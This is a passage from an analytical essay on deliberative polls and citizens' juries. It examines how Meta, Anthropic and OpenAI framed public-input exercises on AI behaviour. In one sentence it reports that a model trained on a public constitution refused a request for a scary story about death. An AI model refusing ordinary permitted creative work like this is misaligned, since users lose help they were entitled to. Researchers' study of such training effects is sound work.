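If high-status members usually win arguments, opinion in a group should move towards what they thought at the start. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for this in 21 deliberative polls, which gave them 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue. With opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, their measure is

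D = (group average after − group average before) × R

R is 1 if the group's privileged members started above the group average and −1 if they started below it. D is therefore positive when the group as a whole moves towards its privileged members. The results were:

| Privileged members | Average D | Share of cases with movement towards them |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
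| Higher income | 0.000 | 48.5% |
| All three at once | −0.015 | 46.6% |

Groups' opinions shifted by an average of 0.092 per issue, counting movement in either direction. The average movement towards men's views was 0.008, less than a tenth of that. Groups moved away from the views of their privileged members slightly more often than towards them.

Luskin and colleagues also report how far each side moved. Women moved 0.027 towards men's starting position, and men moved 0.033 towards women's. The better educated moved 0.057 towards the less educated, who moved only 0.023 towards them. These results are encouraging, but random error could produce some of the movement. If men in one group happen to give unusually high answers on the first questionnaire, their answers will tend to be closer to the average on the second, even if nobody has persuaded them.

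The figures for people with all three advantages are harder to interpret. Everyone else, over 80% of participants, moved 0.066 towards this privileged group, which moved 0.031 the other way. Weighting these movements by the size of each side gives an overall shift of about 0.05 towards the privileged, but the reported average is −0.015. Differences in the make-up of the discussion groups could explain part of the discrepancy, but probably not all. The separate results for gender, education and income are safer to rely on.

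D is also a poor measure of who persuaded whom when both sides start with similar opinions. Suppose a group has equal numbers of men and women, and support for a policy starts at 0.61 among the men and 0.59 among the women. The men do most of the talking and convince everyone that the policy will cost more than expected. The group average falls from 0.60 to 0.50. D is −0.10, which counts as movement away from the men, although the men made cost the issue.

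The researchers, who include Fishkin, interpret the result as a sign that participants weighed the merits of the arguments. But as with the earlier tests of group composition, an average close to zero could also mean that participants followed the briefing materials rather than each other.

### Why a moderated poll might be different

Ballot secrecy alone cannot explain the contrast with Karpowitz and Mendelberg's groups, because those groups also voted secretly. But their five members had to reach a decision that would bind them all, while participants in a deliberative poll don't have to reach a collective decision. Luskin and colleagues argue that having to decide together encourages people to go along with whichever position seems to be winning. Deliberative polls also discourage participants from announcing which policy they favour before the final questionnaire, so there is less of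 a winning side to join.

Moderators may also matter. They invite quiet people to speak and stop others from dominating, which nobody did in the experiment. In 2009 research cited by Luskin and colleagues, Alice Siu found that advantaged and disadvantaged participants in deliberative polls spoke for about the same length of time. But the American polls that compared active and passive moderators found no effect on opinions. Karpowitz and colleagues point out that moderators generally try to get every view aired, not to equalize speaking time, and seldom pay attention to gender.

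The two lines of research also measured different things. Women in a poll could speak less than men and still keep their own opinions in a private questionnaire. D would then be small even if nobody had discussed what those women thought the issue was about.

Participants in a poll have to agree on the questions their group sends to the experts, and a frame that one member raises may be dropped at that stage, as the Austrian woman's point about labourers was. Organizers could check whether privileged members have more influence over framing by comparing what each person raised in the group with the questions the group sent.

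### A secret ballot or a joint statement

In November 2006, Finnish researchers tested how the form of a group's decision affects its members. *Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power* (Setälä, Grönlund and Herne, 2010) reports that 135 people met to consider whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear power plant. The researchers had polled a random sample of 2,500, but only 592 replied and 244 of those volunteered to take part (Grönlund, Setälä and Herne, 2008, *Deliberation and Civic Virtue*). The participants were therefore more interested in politics than most of their neighbours.

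Participants read a briefing and questioned four experts, two for nuclear power and two against. They then split at random into 12 groups and talked for three hours. Each person began by naming a viewpoint they wanted the group to discuss, which gave everyone at least one chance to introduce a frame. Moderators intervened only in particular circumstances, such as when someone dominated the discussion.

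Six groups then voted yes, no or blank in a secret ballot. The other six wrote a common statement, following a fixed procedure that the researchers had designed partly to avoid extreme group pressure. The procedure encouraged members to look for agreement on the relevant facts and viewpoints, a form of meta-agreement.

The two kinds of group did not differ systematically in how opinions changed or in signs of social pressure. Members of the statement groups learned more, perhaps because they had to work out what they could say together.

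The result is evidence against the fear that writing a joint text forces people to change their minds. But about 67 people in each condition is a small sample. If opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error on the difference between conditions would be more than 8 points. The procedure also protected dissenters unusually well. They might face more pressure in a group that had to produce a single recommendation by the end of the afternoon, with no rules for writing it.

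Private opinions also don't show what happens to a minority's frame in the group's official answer. Suppose a jury of 12 considers street cameras, and nine members see the issue as crime while three see it as privacy. A secret ballot might split nine to three. The three have lost nothing by speaking honestly, but the council learns only that some people were opposed, not that they objected on privacy grounds.

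A joint statement could tell the council more or even less, depending on its wording. If the jury writes that it supports cameras as long as signs warn residents, privacy becomes a detail of a plan against crime. If the statement says that three members thought the real question was whether the council should be able to follow people around town, it preserves their frame as an alternative to the majority's. All 12 jurors could approve either version. Requiring unanimity gives the three a reason to insist on the second, but it also pressures them to accept the first so that everyone can go home.

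Some juries write statements without choosing a side. The University of Turku's *An increase in knowledge changed voting intentions in the referendum* describes a citizens' jury that, before a referendum on merging the Finnish municipalities of Korsholm and Vaasa, set out the key facts and the main arguments for and against. Such a statement protects a minority's arguments better than a recommendation does. But it protects a minority's frame only if the jurors think a different definition of the issue is worth including, since the arguments on both sides could all be about the same thing, such as money.

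### When other people read the statement

The frame that a jury adopts in its final text can reach far more people than served on the jury. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of voters spends four or five days studying a ballot measure and writes a one-page guide, which the state puts in its official voters' pamphlet. Ársælsson and Gastil (2025), in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics*, pooled survey experiments on 13 such reviews in five states, with more than 10,000 respondents, to find out whether the guides mainly benefited groups that were already privileged.

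Reading a statement improved people's knowledge of the measure. The gains were similar across many groups of voters, though slightly smaller for racial and ethnic minorities and in some income brackets. Differences in prior knowledge or in faith in deliberation did not explain the smaller gains. A Finnish field experiment by Leino, Jäske and Setälä (2026), summarized in the University of Turku's *Citizens' Jury Statement Increased Readers' Knowledge of the Issue*, also found that people learned from a jury's statement, in this case on forest policy.

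These results are mostly reassuring about readers, but they do not show whose view of the issue the panels adopted. The knowledge questions in the American surveys tested factual claims contained in the statements, so a reader could answer all of them correctly without learning that two panel members had wanted to discuss something else. Ársælsson and Gastil cite earlier evidence that members of minorities can be very persuasive inside mini-publics and that final statements represent their views well. This evidence tempers the laboratory results, in which lone women fared badly under majority rule.

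### Choosing between a poll and a jury

A deliberative poll is the safer choice when organizers already know which frames matter. They can include questions about each frame in the questionnaire, and the answers of someone who barely spoke, or whom others kept interrupting, count as much as those of the most confident participant. But a frame missing from the questionnaire will also be missing from the results, however many people talked about it.

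A citizens' jury is better than a deliberative poll at finding frames that the organizers did not anticipate, because jurors write in their own words. But whether a jury finds one depends much more on how its members treat each other, because a jury usually has only one group, which writes one text. A poll may have 20 groups, so if one group ignores a point, another group may take it up.

Karpowitz and Mendelberg's results suggest that groups should decide unanimously when men outnumber women and by majority rule when women are a large majority. This advice is hard to apply to a jury that mirrors its community, which would have about as many women as men. The experiment used groups of five, so it could not test an even split. A jury with more women than men may also include only one person under 25 and two renters. Majority rule might then help the women but hurt the young person and the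 renters.

Extreme imbalances are rare in a full jury but more common at small tables. If organizers draw 12 people at random from a public that is half women, the jury will have two women or fewer about 2% of the time. A table of five drawn the same way will have one woman or none about 19% of the time. Organizers who split a jury into small tables can avoid this by choosing who sits where.

Organizers of a citizens' jury can record each juror's view separately, as a deliberative poll does. Before drafting begins, they can ask each juror to write down privately what the issue is mainly about, and publish the answers next to the recommendations. The jurors would still have to agree on a text, but the council would know if five of them thought the issue was mainly about something else.

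## How did organizers frame the choices in deliberative polls on AI behaviour?

Since 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several deliberative polls with technology companies on how AI systems should behave. The companies have a stake in the answers, because they sell the products in question and help to set the topics. Three of these polls dealt with chatbots and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf:

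| | Chatbots | AI agents | Industry-wide forum on AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | October 2024 | November 2025 |
| Countries | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | India, United States |
| Participants | 1,545 | 887 | 503 |
| Companies | Meta | Meta | Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal |

Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, calls its own polls Community Forums.

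### A weekend on chatbots

The 2023 forum took place online over two days, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that Meta chose the four countries, all of which had many Meta users. The polling firm YouGov recruited people from its online panels, and 39% of those invited took part. The small groups met by video, and software managed the discussion. A control group of 1,108 people answered both questionnaires without seeing the briefing or attending the forum.

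Participants rated 38 proposals, each with background material and a list of pros and cons. Meta says it developed the materials for its forums with the Stanford lab and outside experts. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural science to public policy, says it designed and ran the 2023 event. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and provided many of the experts, so participants who wanted a view from outside the briefing were often asking people who had helped approve it.

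On many subjects, participants accepted a practice as long as users knew about it. By the end, 52% to 63% of participants, depending on the country, favoured making chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user is informed, but only 15% to 24% favoured it even if the user is not informed. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. Participants also became more aware of some problems, so this rise doesn't mean that the materials were simply promotional. In Spain, for example, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by 11 points.

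### What was open to choice

The proposals were all about which principles should guide generative AI's "engagement with users", which frames the issue as how a product treats the person using it.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, which uses deliberative polls to judge chatbots' influence on opinion, reprint 36 of the proposals. They fall under six headings: humanlike chatbots, flexibility of responses, consistency versus unpredictability, perspectives, sources, and standardization versus personalization. Typical proposals read:

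- "AI chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default"
- "AI chatbots should draw perspectives from the country in which they were created"
- "Users should be able to control the level of AI chatbot predictability or unpredictability"

Participants could reject some designs outright. For example, one end of the scale on humanlike chatbots was that companies should never design them that way. But no proposal addressed whether companies should release chatbots at all, who should own them, or whether a company, its users or a government should make the rules. The event's web page, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, announced a discussion of "how tech companies should develop AI chatbots", which assumes that they should.

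The same page listed misuse, the displacement of workers and dependence on chatbots as risks. Of the 36 proposals, those on romantic relationships relate to dependence, but none deals with workers. The proposals mention people who do not use chatbots mainly as the other person in a relationship that a user gets AI help with.

Thirteen of the 36 proposals depend on whether somebody knows what the chatbot is or does. The questionnaire defined informing users as "somehow reminding or notifying" them. Chang and colleagues treat support for humanlike chatbots "if the user is informed" as a sign that participants valued consent. But a company can notify people without giving them any way to refuse. Some proposals about data mentioned permission or the right to delete a chat history, but those about humanlike design offered only notice. The results therefore cannot show how many participants would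 have wanted more than notice.

The software may also have kept discussion close to the organizers' list, because it led each group through the proposals and their pros and cons. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that the platform can also prompt individual participants with the arguments their group has discussed least. If those arguments come from the briefing, the prompts make discussion more complete without introducing another definition of the issue, much like the moderators' instructions at Tomorrow's Europe.

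### A chatbot that remembers

The proposals on chatbot memory show how much a definition can leave out. Two of them said that AI chatbots "should use the user's past conversations to offer the best user experience", one "even if the user is not informed" and the other "if the user is informed". A third, in nearly the same words, added that users could see and delete their chat history. Support changed as follows:

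| Percentage in favour, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| If the user is informed | 78 → 78 | 77 → 74 | 73 → 84 | 67 → 75 |
| If informed and able to delete the history | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |

The weekend's clearest effect was to turn participants against using conversations without users' knowledge. Most already supported using them with users' knowledge, and the average rating of that proposal changed significantly only in Spain.

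Chang and colleagues report the ratings but not the pros and cons that participants saw, though the questionnaire contains an argument on each side. The argument in favour, "the best user experience", is part of the proposal itself. The argument against is in one of the general statements about AI, that chatbots require personal information and so raise concerns about privacy and data security. Between 66% and 74% agreed with that statement by the end. Together, the two arguments make the issue look like a trade-off between better service and privacy, and make notice and deletion look like ways to get both.

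A chatbot can use past conversations only if a company stores them. The materials could have defined the issue as what a company may do with its record of what people told it in private. A proposal might then have read: "AI companies should be able to keep users' conversations and use them to select advertising, if the user is informed."

In October 2025, Meta announced that it would begin using people's interactions with its AI features to personalize content and advertisements that December (Meta, 2025). It promised to notify people in advance and pointed to controls over the ads they see, so it could argue that it met the condition participants had set. But the phrase "best user experience" gave participants little reason to think about advertising. Someone might like a chatbot that remembers a nut allergy when suggesting recipes and still object to ads based on a conversation about divorce.

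The published data don't show how opinion would have moved under the rival definition, because all participants had the same briefing and rated the same proposals. Support might have fallen sharply, or it might have hardly changed, since many people already accept advertising in return for free services. A proper test would also need to separate the effect of the frame from the effect of the added purpose. For example, one version could say that the chatbot "remembers" conversations and another that the company "stores" them, while both describe the same use of those conversations.

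Results for two related proposals suggest that the headline finding could depend on which one is emphasized. By the end, 71% of American participants wanted chatbots to use people's online activity, with permission, to personalize interactions, but 65% wanted chatbots to prioritize standardized responses that do not rely on user data. At least 35% of American participants, and at least 44% of those in Brazil, must have supported both. These views are compatible if personalization is an optional extra, but a company could cite the first figure as evidence that the public wants personalization, and a critic could cite the second as evidence that it does not.

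### The same freedom in two wordings

Two other proposals allow a rough check on whether the weekend made opinions less dependent on wording. One would have let people interact with chatbots "in any way they desire within legal bounds", whether or not they were informed. The other would have let informed users do anything they liked, "including romantic relationships". As long as romance with a chatbot is legal, anyone who accepts the first proposal should accept such a romance for an informed user. Yet the second was less popular everywhere:

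| | Any legal use, before → after | Any use, including romance, before → after | Gap in points, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 65% → 64% | 38% → 38% | 28 → 26 |
| Germany | 50% → 47% | 26% → 37% | 24 → 10 |
| Spain | 50% → 48% | 30% → 37% | 20 → 10 |
| United States | 46% → 42% | 37% → 37% | 9 → 5 |

The gap shrank over the weekend in all four countries, by more than half in Germany but by almost nothing in Brazil. This modestly supports the optimistic view of deliberation, with evidence from members of the public instead of students. But the wordings are not exact equivalents, and the same people answered both, so the gap is not F. People may also answer more consistently the second time they see a questionnaire, whether or not they have discussed it.

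### The case for a narrow agenda

Organizers can reasonably say that a sponsor can act only on choices it controls. Meta can change what its chatbot remembers, but it cannot decide whether a country nationalizes AI companies. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, promised only feedback on principles for AI when he launched the forum in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023). The Edmonton climate panel had influence for a similar reason.

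The organizers have also been fairly open, which lets outsiders look for framing. They published the ratings of the proposals, and Broxmeyer (2024) wrote for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that other companies, researchers and governments should be able to benefit from the ratings. Outside advisers also reviewed the briefing, which should have caught factual errors and one-sided arguments.

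This defence works well for public ownership but less well for advertising, which Meta does control. In 2023, Meta may not have been planning to use AI conversations for ads, but participants could still have said whether they would accept it. Outside advisers who check the arguments about chatbot memory may not ask what else memory could be used for, and the vetting of the pensions briefing for Tomorrow's Europe had the same limitation. Hewitt and colleagues defend deliberative polling as a standard but acknowledge that experts cannot choose the briefing's contents from a "view from nowhere".

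Deliberative polls can also address regulation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado considered proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions.

### From chatbots to agents

In October 2024, the organizers of Meta's next forum asked, "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" The question assumes that agents should be proactive and personalized, and leaves participants to decide how. Its second part covered how agents and users should interact. The five national samples were independent. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports a control group of 1,033.

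Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially with transparency and user controls, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. They also favoured agents that respond to emotional cues and preferred agents tailored to a culture or region over standardized ones. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

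Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concluded that the public in these countries "supports a vision for personalized AI". The conclusion has some basis, since participants could have preferred standardized agents, but the question had presented this vision to them before they began.

The industry-wide forum of November 2025 had a broader group of sponsors and named more of its reviewers. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the briefing's reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Collective Intelligence Project, and academics from two Indian institutions. Some reviewers again served as experts. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about medical and financial tasks, but more open to them if users had safeguards such as a final say before the agent acts. They also wanted agents to ask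 about cultural norms instead of guessing them.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives the guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. A participant could answer "not for medical decisions", but someone who thought companies were releasing agents too soon had no obvious place to say so. The Collective Intelligence Project, which advised the forum, observed in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that while people debate how much autonomy to give agents, "deployment is happening right now, and decisions are de facto being made".

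In the same month, Meta held a forum on wearable devices such as AI glasses that did ask who should decide. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* reports the answers of 300 Americans and 250 Indians. The Americans preferred to leave most decisions to individuals, but thought schools and workplaces should set their own rules. The Indians leaned slightly towards government rules in public settings. This widened the agenda, but the reported answers are about who may regulate the use of glasses in a classroom or on a street, not about who should set limits on Meta.

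### What the companies did with the answers

Of the six companies, only Meta has described in much detail what it did with such results. *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, credits the forum with guiding Meta's user notifications, its approach to chatbot memory, and a more neutral default style for its agents. It also claims "an overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations if users know about it.

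Support for that proposal was 74% to 84%. Support for training chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, not romance, was almost as high on average, at 73% to 78%, and slightly higher in Brazil and Germany. Meta may have acted on support for this restriction, but its summary omits it and gives prominence to a finding that favours a product feature.

It is also hard to know what Meta would have done without the forum. Even if Meta had already planned to give its chatbot a memory, it could truthfully say that public feedback had informed the details. Meta makes a more specific claim about its 2022 forum on harassment in virtual worlds, which it says played a direct role in adding an automatic muting tool. After the industry-wide forum, Joelle Pineau of Cohere said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests they confirmed the company's priorities more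 than they changed them.

Meta has promised to publish more about its use of the results, and the Stanford lab planned calls to tell past participants what happened to their advice. These steps would make it easier to notice when a company ignores a finding. Meta also says it can keep using the 2023 results because they concern basic values. That is doubtful for chatbot memory, since people who approved of it in 2023 had not heard about the advertising.

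Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, argued in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that "voluntary experiments" such as company forums "aren't enough" and called on policymakers to create frameworks that encourage public deliberation. The lab has meanwhile continued to work with industry. It announced a second industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics, and scheduled a symposium for that July on trust in AI and the obstacles people face in adopting it.

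## Does it help if participants write the statements themselves?

Participants in Meta's forums could only rate proposals written by others. If the organizers overlooked an issue, such as advertising based on conversations, participants could not add it. One solution is to let participants write the proposals. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, which later advised the industry-wide forum on agents. They had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, then trained a model on the rules with the widest support.

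Constitutional AI trains a model using a written list of principles called a constitution. A grader model decides which of two responses to a prompt better fits a principle, and the model being trained learns from many such decisions. Anthropic's employees had put together the constitution that Claude used at the time. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used the same method with a different constitution. They disclose the choices they made, so outsiders can see where the organizers' frame remained.

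### Recruitment and the opening question

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The organizers did not match for race because they relied on the traits the company tracked. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, the organizers received more spam and off-topic statements.

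Huang and colleagues assumed the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having read about it and discussed it. The screen probably favoured people who were already interested in the technology over people who might only encounter it when an employer or a bank used it on them.

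The web page opened with "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" Participants read that a leading AI lab would use the rules to instruct the chatbot directly. As in Meta's forums, the issue was how a product should treat its users. A participant who thought the lab should slow down or share its profits would have had to write that as a rule for a chatbot. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not seek public input on how AI companies are organized or governed.

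### The organizers' examples

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organizers provided 21 seed statements as examples. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed statements that the organizers considered out of scope. Some of these people had probably misunderstood the task, but others may have wanted to talk about something else.

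The organizers based seven seed statements on Anthropic's existing constitution and wrote others to represent a wider range of views, including one on free speech and one on the needs of marginalized communities. Huang and colleagues think the seeds had little effect on the result, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

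The published lists partly support them. Nine of the 21 seeds (43%) reappear among the final 75 principles, either alone or merged with similar statements. Slightly less than half of all statements were included, so the seeds had no obvious advantage in the vote. Five of the nine came from Anthropic's constitution. None of the eight seeds that the organizers had marked as potentially controversial was included, although one principle on conspiracy theories resembles one of them.

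The seeds could also have influenced what participants wrote. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. The earliest participants therefore read all the organizers' examples before writing anything, and later ones read what the earlier ones had written. All 21 seeds were about what "the AI" should or shouldn't do, so a statement about what the company should do would have looked out of place.

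Participants still raised new topics. Several wrote that the AI should be accessible to people with disabilities, which neither the seeds nor Anthropic's constitution had specifically mentioned. A poll with fixed proposals would have covered accessibility only if the organizers had thought of it. Participants also wanted the AI to be creative and to ask for clarification when it did not understand a question. Huang and colleagues found that the public constitution shared only about half of its concepts with Anthropic's.

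### From 1,127 statements to 275

Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderation removed about three quarters of the statements, many of them presumably duplicates or nonsense. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the project, the Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, using criteria the two organizations had agreed beforehand. It also removed hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible statements, and those about what the product could do rather than what values it should have.

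Feasibility and relevance are the criteria most likely to remove a counterframe. Moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution cannot give a model the means to report anything. They also rejected a statement that began "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record". Many people would dislike this idea, but it concerns who should have access to AI rather than how a chatbot should reply. Participants never voted on it, so the results cannot show how much support it had.

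The moderators do not seem to have removed statements just for being odd, since "AI should be an ordained minister" stayed in and lost the vote. Anthropic also published the data from before and after processing, so critics can read the rejected statements.

### Which statements counted as the public's view

Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, and here it found two, of 708 and 386 people before the organizers removed invalid participants. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated chance that a random member of each group agrees:

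GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose 90% of group A and 85% of group B agree with a statement. Its score is about 0.77, which is above the cutoff of 0.723, so it would get in. If everyone in group A agrees but only 60% of group B does, the score is 0.60 and the statement would be left out, although 86% of all participants are in favour. If support were equal in both groups, a statement would need about 85% to get in.

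*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, describes this process as "a kind of rule by the majority". That is only partly right, because the rule lets the smaller group block statements that a large majority supports. But the rule protects only minorities that Polis identifies as a group. If 5% of participants strongly object to a statement and are spread across both groups, their votes will barely affect its score.

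The organizers based the cutoff on Anthropic's constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, partly because they knew training worked with a list of about that length. The median score was 0.70, so many statements fell close to the cutoff. If the votes were spread evenly, each surviving statement would have about 140. A score near the cutoff would then have a 95% margin of error of about 0.1 either way, so chance probably decided whether many of these statements got in.

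Selecting for wide agreement also favours statements that are too vague to oppose. The final list includes instructions to choose the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable". The organizers had offered participants two seed statements that posed a hard choice between rival frames. One put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and the other put individual liberty and personal responsibility above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across both groups, so the organizers' selection rule removed both, and the constitution doesn't address the conflict between them.

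Huang and colleagues see the high level of agreement as a sign of common ground, but they recognize that people may agree on a principle and disagree on how to apply it. Nearly everyone can support fairness while meaning different things by it, as supporters and opponents of gender quotas often do.

### Turning statements into principles

The organizers merged similar statements so that an idea would not count more just because many people had proposed it. Anthropic admits that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and is not sure it made the right decision. Anthropic's own constitution is repetitive, with the word "harmless" appearing six times. The organizers also gave all the public principles equal weight, so the principle of choosing the "least scary" response counted as much as the one against torture.

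They then rewrote the statements as instructions for choosing between two responses. They tried to change as little as possible, but some of the meaning was lost:

| Participants' statement | What the grader model looked for |
|---|---|
| "AI should only be used as a tool for good" | The response "most oriented towards the good" |
| "AI should never control humans" | The response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" |
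| "Never sexually harass" | The response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users" |

The first statement is about what people do with AI, and it limits companies and governments as much as chatbots. After the organizers merged it with two others, it described a quality of the chatbot's replies. The second could be about who holds power in society, but a grader model can apply it only to the wording of a response. The third was an absolute ban that protected everyone, but it became a comparison that depends on how users see the response. It therefore no longer clearly covers a request for a harassing message to a colleague.

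Anthropic had considered a less intrusive method, inserting each public statement unchanged into a standard sentence asking for the response most consistent with it. It decided against this because the result would have differed from the style it knew to work.

### What the model learned

The organizers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one written by Anthropic. The models scored about equally on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and human raters found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, Huang and colleagues report a barely significant advantage of 22 Elo points for the model with Anthropic's constitution. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 53% of comparisons.

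The public model was less biased in all nine categories of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The improvement was especially large for disability, which may reflect the participants' interest in accessibility. Anthropic calls the overall difference clear but small. The organizers trained only one model for each constitution, so it is hard to know how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

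Some of the models' answers differed more noticeably, though the researchers had written the prompts to bring out differences. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model said it had no view. Asked for a very scary story about death, the standard model wrote one, but the public model refused. Huang and colleagues connect the refusal with the principle about being "least scary".

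Participants may not have expected that result. Someone who agrees that AI should not be scary could be thinking of a threatening machine rather than a ghost story. The organizers did not show participants examples of model behaviour, but Huang and colleagues suggest including them in future.

The organizers also used the same training prompts for both models, which Anthropic calls "likely a mistake" because some public principles may have had little to do with those prompts. A model cannot learn much from a principle about accessibility if hardly any of the prompts involve disability. The researchers did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

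Comparing the two models shows that replacing Anthropic's list with the public's had some effect. All participants went through the same process, so the comparison can't show how much the public's list depended on the opening question, the seeds or the moderation. F is therefore unknown for this exercise too.

The exercise did not test deliberation either. Anthropic describes it as an "online deliberation process", but participants only wrote statements and voted. Huang and colleagues list discussion between participants as a possible improvement. Participants may have encountered new considerations by reading each other's statements, much as Druckman's participants saw the opposite frame without talking to anyone. But the organizers did not ask participants for their views beforehand, so nobody can tell whether reading the statements changed their minds.

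### OpenAI's ten experiments

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding democratically how AI should behave, though the results would not bind the company. Its call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and decides on an outcome.

OpenAI supplied a list of eight policy questions, but teams could write their own. Some of the eight were more open than Meta's question about agents. One asked in which cases, "if any", AI assistants should offer emotional support, so participants could answer "none". All eight were about the behaviour or content of AI systems, partly because OpenAI could test changes in behaviour by comparing versions of a model. OpenAI acknowledged that the public might also have views on economic effects and how benefits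 are distributed, but it left these topics outside the scope of the grants.

According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), some teams built tools for discussion by video, and the Philippine news organization Rappler held focus groups online and in person. Another team, Inclusive.AI, had people distribute voting tokens among statements to show how strongly they felt. Only the projects with discussion could have tested whether discussion reduces framing effects, and only if they had also varied the frame.

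One project, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans, even on vaccine information. This is encouraging, but the process was designed to find widely supported proposals, so agreement on the final guidelines is weak evidence of how divided people were on everything else. A small group in each session strongly objected to any restriction on which questions an AI could answer, and still disagreed with the outcome.

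A clause saying that the policy should be updated regularly as AI develops also emerged in several groups in the same project, with 85% support on average. Besides considering what the rule should be, participants asked for a way to change it.

Many teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. OpenAI concludes that a process should be thorough enough to capture values that rarely change, and sensitive enough, or repeated often enough, to detect meaningful changes of opinion. Some of the changes the teams found could also have come from differences in who took part or how they asked their questions. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, which is another reason to worry about Anthropic's screen.

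### Judging answers instead of rules

OpenAI formed a team to build on the grants, and in August 2025 it published a larger study, *Collective alignment*. The study compared the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Without reading the document, participants ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts from best to worst. They also explained their rankings, scored a set of criteria and wrote criteria of their own.

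This avoids the problem with "least scary", because people could see what they were choosing. But the organizers had selected the prompts and generated the responses, intending three of the four to represent different realistic opinions. A participant who disliked all four could say so in the explanation but still had to rank them.

OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement for each pair of responses, a random ranking would agree 50% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

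The 80% may overstate support for the document itself. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have chosen responses that people like even where the text was unclear. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the text.

A researcher and an automated system then separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Staff reviewed the proposals and adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. It had reasons to keep the final decision, since someone who ranks one political message at a time is not considering what happens when a model writes millions of them. But a group discussion could have raised this concern, and the study did not include one. The study was not a democratic process under OpenAI's 2023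 definition, because participants did not deliberate or make the decisions.

OpenAI also said that changes at higher levels of the Model Spec's hierarchy of instructions were less likely to succeed. The public therefore had the best chance of influencing defaults, many of which individual users can already override.

### Public input to the documents of 2026

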